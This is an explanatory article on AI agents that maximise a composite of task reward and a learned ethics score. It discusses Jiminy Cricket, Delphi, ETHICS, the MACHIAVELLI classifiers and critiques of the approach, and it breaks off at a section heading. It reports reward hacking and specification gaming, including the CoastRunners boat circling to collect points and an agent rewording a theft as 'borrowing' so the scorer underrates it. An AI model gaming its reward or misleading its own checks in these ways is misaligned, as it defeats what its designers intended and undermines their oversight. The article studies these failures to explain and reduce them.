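# Agents that maximise a composite score containing a learned estimate of ethics

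## How an agent chooses by a single score

An artificial agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and takes an action. Many agents score each available action and take the one with the highest score. A designer who wants the agent to behave acceptably as well as succeed at its task can make the score reflect both. To do so, the designer trains a separate model to estimate how wrong an action is, multiplies the estimate by a weight, and subtracts the result from the action's value for the task.

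An agent of this kind ranks its options by a composite score, a single number that combines several objectives. Part of that score comes from a separate model, the ethics scorer, which takes a described action, such as "I steal the key", and returns a number for how acceptable or wrong it is. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) built such agents for text adventure games in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, and some training methods for language models use much the same arithmetic.

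### Reward, policy and Q-value

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which may be a game, a simulated house or a conversation with a user. After each action, the environment changes state and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well that step went. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its action in each situation, or the probability of each possible action. Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole run, so the agent may take an action that earns little reward now if it leads to more later.

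Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the total from time t onwards, called the return, as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth about 0.86 today, and after 17 steps about 0.84. With γ at 0 the agent takes account of nothing beyond its next move.

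A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the return from taking a particular action in a particular situation and then following its policy. The estimate matters because rewards often come late. Picking up a key may earn no points, but its Q-value should be high if the key opens a treasure room twenty moves later. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent improves these estimates from experience. After each step, it moves the old estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action now available.

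An agent with Q-values needs a rule for choosing an action. The simplest is argmax, which chooses the action with the highest score. Murphy compares it with the Boltzmann policy, which only makes higher-scoring actions more probable. For two actions with estimated rewards of 4.90 and 5.10, one setting of the Boltzmann policy picks the second 55 percent of the time. Argmax picks it every time, as it would if the estimates were 1 and 9, because it ignores the size of the difference.

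An agent with an ethics scorer applies argmax to the composite score. Write Q(s, a) for the task value of action a in situation s, W(a) for the scorer's estimate of how wrong the action is, and w for the weight that the designer puts on wrongness. The general rule is then

chosen action = argmax over a of [ Q(s, a) − w · W(a) ]

Hendrycks and colleagues tried this form as one variant, but their main version subtracts a fixed penalty whenever the estimate passes a threshold.

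### Stealing, asking or waiting

Suppose that an agent in a text game needs a key that belongs to another character. It can steal the key, ask for it, or wait. Stealing is the surest way to make progress and has a task value of 8. Asking sometimes fails, so its value is 5, and waiting achieves nothing. The ethics scorer rates wrongness on a scale from 0 to 1 and returns 0.7 for stealing, 0.1 for asking and 0.02 for waiting. (Trained models rarely return an exact zero, even for harmless acts.)

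| Action | Task value | Wrongness | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 10 | Score at w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the key | 8 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 1 | −62 |
| Ask for the key | 5 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 4 | −5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.2 | −2 |

The agent steals when the weight w is 1, asks when it is 10 and does nothing when it is 100. It switches actions where two scores are equal. Stealing and asking tie when 8 − 0.7w = 5 − 0.1w, which gives w = 5. Asking and doing nothing tie when 5 − 0.1w = −0.02w, which gives w = 62.5. So the agent steals below 5, asks between 5 and 62.5, and does nothing above 62.5.

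The moral estimates are the same in every column. Stealing always has a wrongness of 0.7, and the scorer ranks the three actions in an order that most people would accept. Yet the agent's behaviour ranges from theft to paralysis, depending only on the weight w. The ethics scorer's success on a test of moral judgement is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will behave. Predicting its behaviour also requires knowing w and the size of the task values.

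The weight sets how much task value is needed to offset a given amount of wrongness. At w = 10, an extra 0.1 of wrongness lowers the composite score as much as losing one point of task value. If the game's makers multiplied all their points by ten, the task values would become 80, 50 and 0, and the switching points would move to 50 and 625. An agent with w = 10 would then steal instead of asking, even though the scorer and the weight had not changed.

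The paralysis at weights above 62.5 is of a different kind. Hardly anyone would see a moral difference between asking for a key and waiting, and their ethics scores differ by only 0.08. But multiplied by a weight that large, the 0.08 comes to more than the five points that asking is worth.

### Why designers want one number

Because of this sensitivity, a designer might prefer to keep the two quantities separate, but two separate lists often fail to settle what the agent should do. Stealing scores better than asking on task value but worse on wrongness, and nothing in the lists determines which difference matters more. A single score ranks every option against every other, so the agent can always choose, even when the options include actions its designers never considered.

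A single score is also practical because standard training methods work with one number. Q-learning stores one value per action in each situation, and the other large family of methods adjusts the policy directly to increase one expected return. Once the score includes the ethical penalty, a designer can use these algorithms unchanged. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued more generally in 2021 that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes that argument and disputes it.

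The practice reflects a broader idea, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of one number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the requirements that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. Some of these requirements are substantial. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a designer who encodes goals in a reward has already ruled out goals that cannot be compared with one another and goals that share no common measure.

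People are most likely to object to this kind of trade-off when it involves ethics. Someone may hold that no amount of progress in a game makes up for a theft, and so reject any exchange rate between the two. A designer can imitate that prohibition by making w very large. In the key example, this stops the agent from stealing, but if w is above 62.5 it also stops the agent from asking.

### Proxy and target

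Each half of the composite score is a proxy, a quantity that the agent optimises in place of the target, which is what its designers want. Points in the game stand in for doing the task well, and the scorer's output stands in for actual wrongness.

Designers mostly use proxies because they have to. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the target may occur too rarely for an agent to learn from it, or may be too hard to specify. The second problem is severe for the ethical half of the score. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) notes that ordinary tasks have measurable objectives and examples of right answers, whereas judgements of an agent's moral conduct vary with the judge, the time and the context. Designers will find out if the agent fails to open the door, but they may have no agreed answer to check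 the scorer's estimate of the theft against.

A proxy can track its target well for as long as nobody acts on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone leans on it for purposes of control. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with banks. If a regulator requires a certain level of capital reserves, accountants rearrange the balance sheets to reach it, and the reported figure becomes a poorer guide to whether the bank is sound. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, traces that sentence to a 1997 article by Strathern on audit in British universities. ("Target" in the slogan means the thing people aim at, which in the vocabulary above is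 the proxy.)

Two further terms describe what can happen when an agent optimises a proxy. Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward in a way that does not serve the target, or damages it. Many writers, including Dharna and colleagues, treat the two terms as synonyms, and in most cases the same behaviour fits both.

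In a classic case, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which most people would take the aim to be finishing the course quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score was a good proxy for finishing the race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Dharna and colleagues think it unlikely that the agent would have learned to circle without the lagoon, so a designer who had inspected only the reward could have missed the problem.

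Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a formal definition. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

The policy π′ scores higher than π on the proxy but is actually worse. One such pair is enough to meet the definition, even if no agent ever moves from π to π′. The key example contains such a pair at w = 1. Stealing has a composite score of 7.3 and asking has 4.9, but a designer who installed an ethics scorer presumably wanted the agent to ask.

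### Where trouble can enter

The general rule can go wrong because of the scorer's errors, the things the scorer omits, how the scores are combined, or how strongly the agent maximises the result.

Under argmax, an error in the ethics estimate matters only if it changes which option scores highest. For example, the agent might phrase the theft as "borrow the key while the owner sleeps", and the scorer, trained on many innocent sentences about borrowing, might return 0.2 where 0.7 would be right. At w = 10 the disguised theft scores 8 − 2 = 6, against 4 for asking, so the agent steals. With the right estimate, the theft would have scored 8 − 7 = 1 and the agent would not have stolen. Most errors do no such harm. Overrating the wrongness of waiting, for instance, would have changed nothing, because waiting was already losing. But a search for the highest score tends to find options whose wrongness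 the scorer underestimates.

No value of the weight w can correct for a harm that the scorer misses. Suppose the owner of the key will be punished for handing it over. A scorer that is given only the words "ask for the key" cannot account for this punishment, so the harm adds nothing to the sum. Raising w only multiplies the wrongness that the scorer has registered.

The combined score can mislead the agent even if every estimate is accurate. The weight may be wrong for the purpose. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a classification by Pan and colleagues in which misweighting is one of three types of faulty proxy. The subtraction also makes a moral assumption, that enough task value can outweigh any wrong. At w = 10, the agent asks for a key when stealing it is worth 8 points and asking is worth 5. If stealing is worth 80 points instead,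 it scores 73 after the subtraction and asking scores 4, so the agent steals the key.

How strongly an agent maximises its score depends on how many options it examines and how strictly it picks the best-scoring one. A slight flaw in the objective may be harmless if the search is weak. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designer intended. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a similar change can happen within a single training run, where a high proxy reward goes with real quality early on but the proxy later becomes unreliable in regions unlike the data used to build it. An agent also has more room to exploit its scorer if it can describe taking a key in any words it likes than if it can only choose to steal,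 ask or wait.

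## How ethical acceptability is turned into a number

The key example assumed the scorer returns 0.7 for stealing. To get such a number in practice, researchers collect descriptions of actions, have people label them, and train a language model to predict the labels. The score is usually the probability that the model assigns to the label "wrong".

### From labels to a probability

The scorer in the Jiminy Cricket agents learned from the commonsense morality part of the ETHICS dataset, which holds about 21,000 scenarios told in the first person. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS to test how well language models predict ordinary moral judgements. The full dataset has more than 130,000 examples, and its other parts cover justice, duties, virtues and well-being.

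Roughly 10,000 of the scenarios are one or two sentences long. Paid crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote these in pairs, with the narrator doing something clearly wrong in one and nothing clearly wrong in the other. Other workers then relabelled each scenario, and the researchers discarded scenarios with low agreement. The longer scenarios come from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the person posting was in the wrong. The researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95 percent agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing.

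The dataset covers the easy part of ethics by design. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. The binary label records whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way, but not how bad the act was.

The next step is fine-tuning, in which researchers take a language model that has already learned general patterns of English and train it further on one task. For each scenario, a classifier of this kind computes a number z and converts it into a probability p that the label is "wrong":

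p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which is −log p if people labelled the scenario wrong and −log(1 − p) if they did not, where p is the model's estimate of the probability that the scenario is wrong. An act labelled wrong adds 0.69 to the loss if p is 0.5 and 0.11 if p is 0.9. Training therefore pushes p towards 1 for every act labelled wrong, whether it is petty theft or murder.

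To score a move in a game, Hendrycks and colleagues put "I" before the command and a full stop after it, then passed the sentence to RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that they had fine-tuned in this way. The scorer received no information about the scene the agent was acting in.

RoBERTa-large was right 90.4 percent of the time on the ordinary commonsense test, where guessing would give 50 percent, and 63.4 percent of the time on a harder version. The harder test had been filtered to reduce superficial cues, such as words that happen to go with one label, so a good part of the 90.4 percent probably came from those cues. Language models have improved greatly since then, but the Jiminy Cricket results relied on this scorer.

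### Delphi and its 1.7 million judgements

Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, applied the same method to far more data. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and put a demonstration online, which drew more than four million queries from the public. They published a journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in 2025.

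Delphi is a language model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its developers trained it on 1.7 million judgements from existing datasets, which they converted to a common question-and-answer format. Most of the judgements came from Social Chemistry, a collection of rules of thumb about everyday conduct, and about 21,000 came from ETHICS. They trained it to classify any situation as good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual) and to return a short phrase such as "it's rude" or "it's dangerous". A designer can get a number from Delphi by reading off the probabilities it gives to the three classes.

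On examples held back from training, Delphi's answers matched crowdworkers' judgements 92.8 percent of the time. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, matched them 79.5 percent of the time without seeing any examples. Jiang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that general training does not fully equip a model to predict moral judgements. Some of the gap may reflect Delphi's familiarity with how these datasets assign labels. The older and weaker GPT-3 rose from 60.2 to 82.8 percent, past GPT-4, when its prompt included some worked examples.

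The judgements come mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States, and Delphi's errors reflect that. It returned "it is normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive. The problem is milder in ETHICS, where annotators in India agreed with 93.9 percent of the commonsense labels, but the researchers had already removed the disputed cases from that test.

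### Rare wrongs and false alarms

A single score for wrongness lumps theft together with deception and violence. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate classifier for each. They used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games in which annotators had labelled the available choices for misconduct. The 15 classifiers cover ten ethical violations, four forms of power-seeking, and harm to other characters' well-being. Each is a fine-tuned copy of ModernBERT, a small and fast language model from 2024. Its input is the scene's text and one available choice, which gives it context that the Jiminy Cricket scorer lacked.

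Across attributes, the classifiers had a mean accuracy of 88.8 percent and a mean recall of 89.6 percent, where recall is the share of real violations flagged. Their mean F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was only 24.4 percent. This suggests very low precision, meaning that only a small share of the flags were correct.

Most of a classifier's alarms can be false because most kinds of violation are rare. For attributes such as killing and trespassing, Mujtaba and colleagues had about 100 positive examples and close to 20,000 negative ones. A classifier that flagged 90 percent of the violations and 11 percent of the harmless choices would raise 90 correct alarms and 2,200 false ones, so only about 4 percent of its alarms would be correct. Accuracy is a poor measure of this problem, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right on 99.5 percent of the same choices.

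The same calculation can be done for each attribute using the published results. Precision is F × R / (2R − F), where R is recall and F is the F1 score. The last column below gives the precision calculated with this formula.

| Attribute | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 95.1% | 96.3% | 0.613 | 45% |
| Deception | 90.6% | 85.3% | 0.435 | 29% |
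| Killing | 92.5% | 94.2% | 0.203 | 11% |
| Stealing | 91.6% | 97.6% | 0.117 | 6% |
| Fairness | 67.0% | 66.7% | 0.026 | 1% |

The figures for stealing imply that about 0.6 percent of the test choices involved theft and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 8 percent of the rest. In 20,000 choices, it would catch about 110 thefts and raise nearly 1,700 false alarms. The classifier for physical harm does much better, partly because physical harm is more common, at about 4 percent of choices.

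The training method also inflates the scores. Mujtaba and colleagues trained each classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, since otherwise it could have done well by ignoring the rare class. But this training produces probabilities suited to data in which half of all choices are violations. Suppose a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, is exactly right for the balanced data. In a game with 100 violations for every 20,000 harmless choices, the odds are 200 times lower, at 0.045 to 1, so the real chance of a violation is about 4 percent.

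Mujtaba and colleagues preferred high recall because a missed violation may let the agent do harm, while a false alarm in these games mostly makes it more cautious. Their agent also compares scores across the choices in a scene instead of applying a fixed cut-off, so a false alarm does no damage if the other choices score just as high. This defence is reasonable for a game but would be weaker for an agent whose inaction has bad consequences, and they recommend work on a better balance between missed violations and false alarms.

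### Probability and severity

Even a classifier that made no mistakes would estimate only how likely people are to call an act wrong, but the agent uses that estimate as a measure of how wrong the act is. Nearly everyone agrees that murder and stealing a child's sweets are both wrong, so an ideal classifier returns a value close to 1 for each, and the two acts receive almost the same penalty in the composite score.

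This can reverse the ranking of two options. Suppose an agent can get past a sick guard either by lying about its name or by withholding the guard's medicine until he passes out. The scorer returns 0.9 for "I lie about my name". The command for the other option is just "I keep the bottle", and the scorer returns 0.5 because the sentence could describe something innocent. If both options have a task value of 8 and w is 10, the lie scores −1 and keeping the bottle scores 3, so the agent keeps the bottle.

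Suppose the designer also rated severity, at 1 for the lie and 20 for endangering the guard. Multiplying probability by severity gives an expected wrongness of 0.9 for the lie and 10 for keeping the bottle. On that measure, the lie is by far the better choice.

In practice, probability and severity are partly related, because many grave acts are also obviously wrong. Delphi offers some evidence of how strong the link is. The researchers wrote 259 situations that add context to a simple act, such as "killing a mosquito" instead of "killing". The added context always moved Delphi's judgement in the same direction as people's. When they also compared the size of the shift, agreement fell to 74.5 percent.

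A probability near 0.5 is not a dependable sign of moral disagreement either, because it may only mean that the model classifies the sentence poorly. In the ETHICS paper, Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 scenarios on which Reddit users had disagreed and tested whether models' predictions were less certain for these than for clear-cut ones. They measured how often a prediction was less certain for a randomly chosen disputed scenario than for a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing would score 50 percent. RoBERTa-large scored 69 percent, and two other models scored below 60.

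One alternative is to train on comparisons. For the well-being part of ETHICS, workers ranked pairs of scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, and the model learned a utility U for each scenario. If s₁ is the more pleasant of the two, the training loss is

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂))

where σ is the same logistic function that turned z into p. This yields a graded scale instead of a yes or no. But the gap between two utilities still reflects how predictable the ranking is. A gap of 2 corresponds to an 88 percent chance that people would rank s₁ higher, whether it is slightly better or vastly better.

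The learned scale ranked some outcomes bizarrely. RoBERTa-large gave a utility of 15.2 to winning $100,000 and 14.9 to winning $101,000. It also placed "Everyone on Earth died" above "I got into a severe car accident". Yet a utility scorer seemed to help with grave acts in the Jiminy Cricket games. Hendrycks and colleagues found that agents using it behaved worse overall than agents using the commonsense scorer, but their score for the most serious wrongs fell from 0.054 to 0.040. The paper reports this as a 34 percent reduction, although those two figures give 26 percent. Both scores are small, so the result is suggestive at best.

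### How far people agree on the labels

A more direct remedy would be to ask people how severe each act is. The Jiminy Cricket games have such labels, but the researchers used them to grade the agents, not to train the scorer. Each label has a valence (good or bad), a target (the agent itself or others) and a degree from 1 to 3. Murder has degree 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. Trained students assigned the labels by reading the games' source code. They marked an act as bad if any aspect of it was bad, even if the circumstances might outweigh that aspect.

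*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) checked these labels by showing each of 210 randomly chosen situations to five crowdworkers, along with the preceding 15 turns of play. The workers considered 81 percent of the situations morally relevant. They agreed with the original valence 67 percent of the time, with valence and target 50 percent of the time, and with the full label, including its degree, 24 percent of the time.

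Part of the mismatch comes from context, since the students had labelled acts without regard to what came before. But the workers also disagreed among themselves. Two workers gave the same valence 83 percent of the time, which sounds high until one allows for chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, does so by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement that random labelling would produce:

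α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The workers' alpha was 0.30 and their observed disagreement was 17 percent, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 24 percent disagreement. Chance disagreement is that low when most labels are the same, about 86 percent of them if there are two possible labels.

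Ammanabrolu and colleagues concluded that the finer labels are noisier proxies for what people find acceptable in context, and graded their agents on valence alone. This is a problem for designers, because an agent that weighs wrongs against points needs an estimate of how severe each wrong is, and severity was the part of the label that people were least able to reproduce on these games.

### Rewording

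A scorer that works from text has to respond to small wording changes that alter the act described and ignore those that don't. Delphi often responds correctly when the act changes. For example, it returned "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

The second part has proved harder. The ETHICS utility model gave 0.2 to "My cup is half full" and −1.7 to "My cup is half empty". Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes a test in which Delphi rated it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children and objected only at $15 billion. People went looking for these examples, so they do not show how common such errors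 are. As a rough indication, GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* put the original Delphi's agreement with human judgements at 92.1 percent in the lab and a little over 80 percent outside it.

Changing one word in a statement can change whether the scorer accepts it. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 8,094 statements that a particular group of people has a particular human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of them, but only 0.2 percent when the researchers changed "have" to "should have". The difference is partly justified, because the first wording can be read as a claim about which rights people currently have. But a designer testing the scorer for bias would get different results depending on the wording.

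Adding a worthy purpose to a terrible act can also mislead Delphi. The researchers give the example of "performing genocide if it creates jobs", which people can easily reason through. They built a hybrid version that breaks a sentence into parts, applies rules such as "do not kill" to each part, and looks for the verdict that best fits all the results. Compared with the original Delphi, its accuracy was 3.7 percent higher on hostile queries of this sort and 2.0 percent lower on ordinary ones.

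Newer language models may still have this problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* that models still rely on surface cues when they judge text. For instance, a model may reject a call to shoot immigrants but accept a suggestion to donate a boat so that they can go home, although both express hostility to immigrants. Chen and colleagues trained models to work through what a reply implies and what would follow from it before judging it, and report better results. These models had between one and four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026, so the experiments don't show how easily rewording would sway those systems.

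### The category-error objection

Some critics think that better data and larger models would not solve the underlying problem. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) describe a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. They argue that moral questions have no such checkable answer, so it is a category error to treat morality as a quantity that a crowd can estimate. At best, a model like Delphi predicts what a poll of a certain population at a certain time would find. Much of that population may be wrong, as majorities once were about slavery and as, in the critics' view, many Europeans are about the Roma today.

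Their second complaint is that the model makes moral judgements, whereas a psychologist who surveys moral opinions only describes them. When a system answers "it's wrong" to a new question, it makes a claim about what people ought to do. Talat and colleagues add that societies revise their moral views through open argument, and that an automated verdict leaves people with nobody to argue with or hold responsible. They therefore call such systems unsafe however accurate they are. They would prefer engineers to build in specific safeguards that, like seat belts, protect people without having to model ethics.

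The Delphi team answers that its system predicts people's moral judgements and does not lay down moral truth. Jiang and colleagues released the data without endorsing every judgement in it, and they state that Delphi is not ready to be an authority for anyone's decisions. They chose to learn from examples partly because a researcher who writes down general principles has to rely much more on personal values. To address the crowd's biases, they draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that considered judgements and principles should be used to correct each other. Delphi supplies only the judgements, and the hybrid version is a first attempt to add the principles. The team also cites research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds substantial moral agreement across societies. The 2021 paper also argues that because AI systems already screen job applicants and drive cars, leaving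 moral considerations out of them is itself a choice with moral consequences.

The reply is convincing for Delphi as research on moral opinion, but less so for an agent with a composite score, because the prediction then helps determine what the agent does. Jiang and colleagues themselves say that Delphi has been used successfully to steer game agents away from harmful actions.

The prediction can still be useful despite this objection. A designer can sensibly want an agent to avoid what most people would condemn, just as a newcomer to a country pays attention to what the locals find offensive. But the designer needs a separate reason to think those people are right. Olson's *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* makes this point about purely empirical systems in general, which must "get lucky with ethical inputs" for their outputs to be ethical.

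## Penalties, vetoes and filters on the agent's actions

A designer with a working ethics scorer still has to decide where to apply its estimate. The estimate can limit which actions the agent considers, change the values it uses to choose among them, or change the reward it receives after acting. Researchers have tried all three methods on the same set of text games, with quite different results.

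### Where the estimate enters

In reward shaping, the designer changes the reward from which the agent learns. Hendrycks and colleagues took half a point off the game's reward r whenever the agent did something wrong:

r′ = r − 0.5 for a wrong action, and r′ = r otherwise

The agent then learns by ordinary Q-learning. When it steals, it loses points, and the Q-values of similar acts gradually fall.

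Policy shaping leaves the reward alone and adjusts the Q-values when the agent chooses. The soft version is the weighted subtraction from the key example, in which W(a) is the scorer's estimate and w is the weight:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − w · W(a)

The thresholded version ignores low estimates and treats all high ones alike:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − w if W(a) > τ, and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) otherwise

Hendrycks and colleagues set the weight w to 10 and the threshold τ to 0.39. A penalty of 10 was so large compared with the Q-values in their games that it worked as a veto.

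A filter removes some actions before the agent compares their values, and the agent then picks among the rest by task value alone. Tennant and colleagues describe a version in which a supervisor program checks each proposed action against norms written in formal logic. If no action complies fully, the supervisor passes on a relaxed set of permissible actions so that the agent can still act. The drawback is that somebody has to write norms that cover every situation the agent may meet.

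The table below applies both kinds of policy shaping to the key example, with w = 10. It includes the disguised theft, "borrow the key while the owner sleeps", which the scorer rated too low, at 0.2.

| Action | Task value | Wrongness | Soft penalty | Thresholded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the key | 8 | 0.7 | 1 | −2 |
| Ask for the key | 5 | 0.1 | 4 | 5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.02 | −0.2 | 0 |
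| "Borrow" the key | 8 | 0.2 | 6 | 8 |

The threshold removes the paralysis that a very large weight caused earlier. Asking for the key has an estimate below 0.39, so it keeps its full value of 5 even if w is 1,000. But the disguised theft also falls below 0.39 and gets no penalty, whereas the soft version takes off 2 points. A threshold therefore helps when the scorer makes small errors about innocent acts, but makes things worse when it badly underestimates how wrong an act is.

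The thresholded penalty also works as a veto only when the stakes are low, since the agent would still choose a theft worth 80 points after a 10-point penalty. A strict filter removes an action before it reaches the agent, so the agent cannot choose it however high its score.

### The Jiminy Cricket games

The main test of these methods is the Jiminy Cricket suite, which Hendrycks and colleagues built from 25 text adventures by Infocom. The player reads a description of a scene and types a command such as "open the door". Together, the games contain 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects. The students who labelled the games' moral content had to learn the language Infocom wrote them in, and spent six months on more than 400,000 lines of source code.

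The games' own scoring is a poor moral guide. One game gives the player points for killing a lizard gruesomely, another gives nothing for helping an old man, and a third has no penalty for blowing pepper in a butler's face. Hendrycks and colleagues had experts write efficient walkthroughs that reach the full score, and 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points in them were labelled immoral. An agent that learns only from points will therefore learn to take some immoral actions.

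In the plain agent, CALM, GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019) reads the scene and proposes a list of commands, and a second network estimates a Q-value for each one. The agent then picks a command using a Boltzmann policy, which favours high Q-values but doesn't always choose the highest. If the game rejects the command as nonsense, the agent tries the remaining candidates from highest Q-value to lowest.

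Each agent trained for 15,000 steps, in episodes of up to 100 commands. Agents tend to get stuck early in these games, so the researchers started them at five different points along the expert's route. This more than tripled the number of distinct moral situations the plain agent met.

The researchers measured completion as the percentage of the remaining points that the agent won. Their immorality score added up the severity of every wrong the agent did to others in an episode. A score of 3 could come from one murder, or from a theft and a trespass.

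| Agent | Immorality | Completion (%) | Immorality per percent completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
| Soft penalty | 2.42 | 3.08 | 0.79 |
| Reward shaping | 2.15 | 3.68 | 0.58 |
| Thresholded penalty | 1.90 | 3.64 | 0.52 |
| Reward shaping, perfect scorer | 1.26 | 3.64 | 0.35 |
| Thresholded penalty, perfect scorer | 0.13 | 3.52 | 0.04 |
| Random choice among the proposals | 2.75 | 0.88 | 3.12 |
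| Human expert | 14.12 | 100 | 0.14 |

The thresholded penalty cut immorality from 3.13 to 1.90, or by 39 percent, with almost no loss in completion. The paper's text reports a 64 percent reduction, which does not match its tables. The researchers may have divided the difference by the smaller score, since the plain agent's score is about 65 percent higher than the shaped agent's. The text also reports an improvement in 23 of the 25 games, but the tables show 22.

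The reduction in immorality varied widely between games. In Starcross, immorality fell from 10.76 to 1.47, and in Moonmist from 9.31 to 2.70. Those two games account for just over half of the total reduction, and across the other 23 immorality fell by about a quarter. The plain agent made no progress in Starcross, so its many immoral actions there earned it no points. It is easier to stop an agent from doing harm that earns nothing than harm that earns points, and some of the headline reduction came from preventing the first kind.

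The effect seems real. Ammanabrolu and colleagues later ran the thresholded agent five times on nearly the same set of games and found a similar drop in the same measure, from 3.17 to 1.98.

### Why the threshold beat the raw score

The soft penalty did worse than the threshold on both immorality and completion, even though it uses the scorer's full estimate and the threshold reduces that estimate to a yes or no. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to noise in the scorer.

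Noise in the scorer can strongly affect the agent's choices under the Boltzmann policy, because each point of difference between two commands' scores multiplies the odds of choosing the higher-scoring one by e, or about 2.7. Suppose that two harmless commands are equally useful, and the scorer gives 0.05 to "open the door" and 0.30 to "cut the rope". With w at 10, the soft penalty creates a gap of 2.5 points, which makes the agent about 12 times more likely to open the door. If the puzzle requires cutting the rope, the agent will rarely try it. With a threshold of 0.39, neither command would be penalised, because both fall below it.

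The soft penalty is also weaker than the thresholded one on some wrong acts that it should strongly penalise. If a wrong act has an estimate of 0.45, it loses 4.5 points under the soft penalty and 10 under the thresholded one. Relative to an unpenalised alternative, the act becomes about 90 times less likely with the soft penalty and about 22,000 times less likely with the thresholded one.

The researchers chose a threshold of 0.39 so that the scorer would wrongly flag 10 percent of innocent commands. To find it, they had the plain agent's language model propose 100 commands at each step of the expert walkthroughs and compared the scorer's flags with the labels. They therefore fitted the threshold to the same games on which they tested the agents. This gave the thresholded version only a slight advantage, because a single number cannot carry much information about 25 games.

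### How much of the remaining harm comes from the scorer

To find out how well the method could work with better moral judgement, the researchers replaced the scorer with an oracle, which took its answers from the games' own labels and so was right by definition. With the same penalty of 10, immorality fell to 0.13.

The learned scorer therefore achieved about 41 percent of the oracle's reduction, and a perfect scorer would have prevented nearly all the harm that remained. The 0.13 that remained even with the oracle probably comes from situations in which every command on the agent's list was wrong. Subtracting 10 from every command's score leaves the odds between them unchanged, so the agent still picks one.

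Part of the gap arises because the scorer's only input was the command, while the labels are in the game's code and depend on what happens when the command is carried out. When the researchers compared a random immoral command with a random innocent one from the walkthroughs, the scorer gave the immoral one the higher estimate 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A human judge who saw only "I take the lamp" would also make mistakes, because the sentence doesn't say whose lamp it is. A better language model with the same input would have closed only part of the gap.

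### Penalties before and after the act

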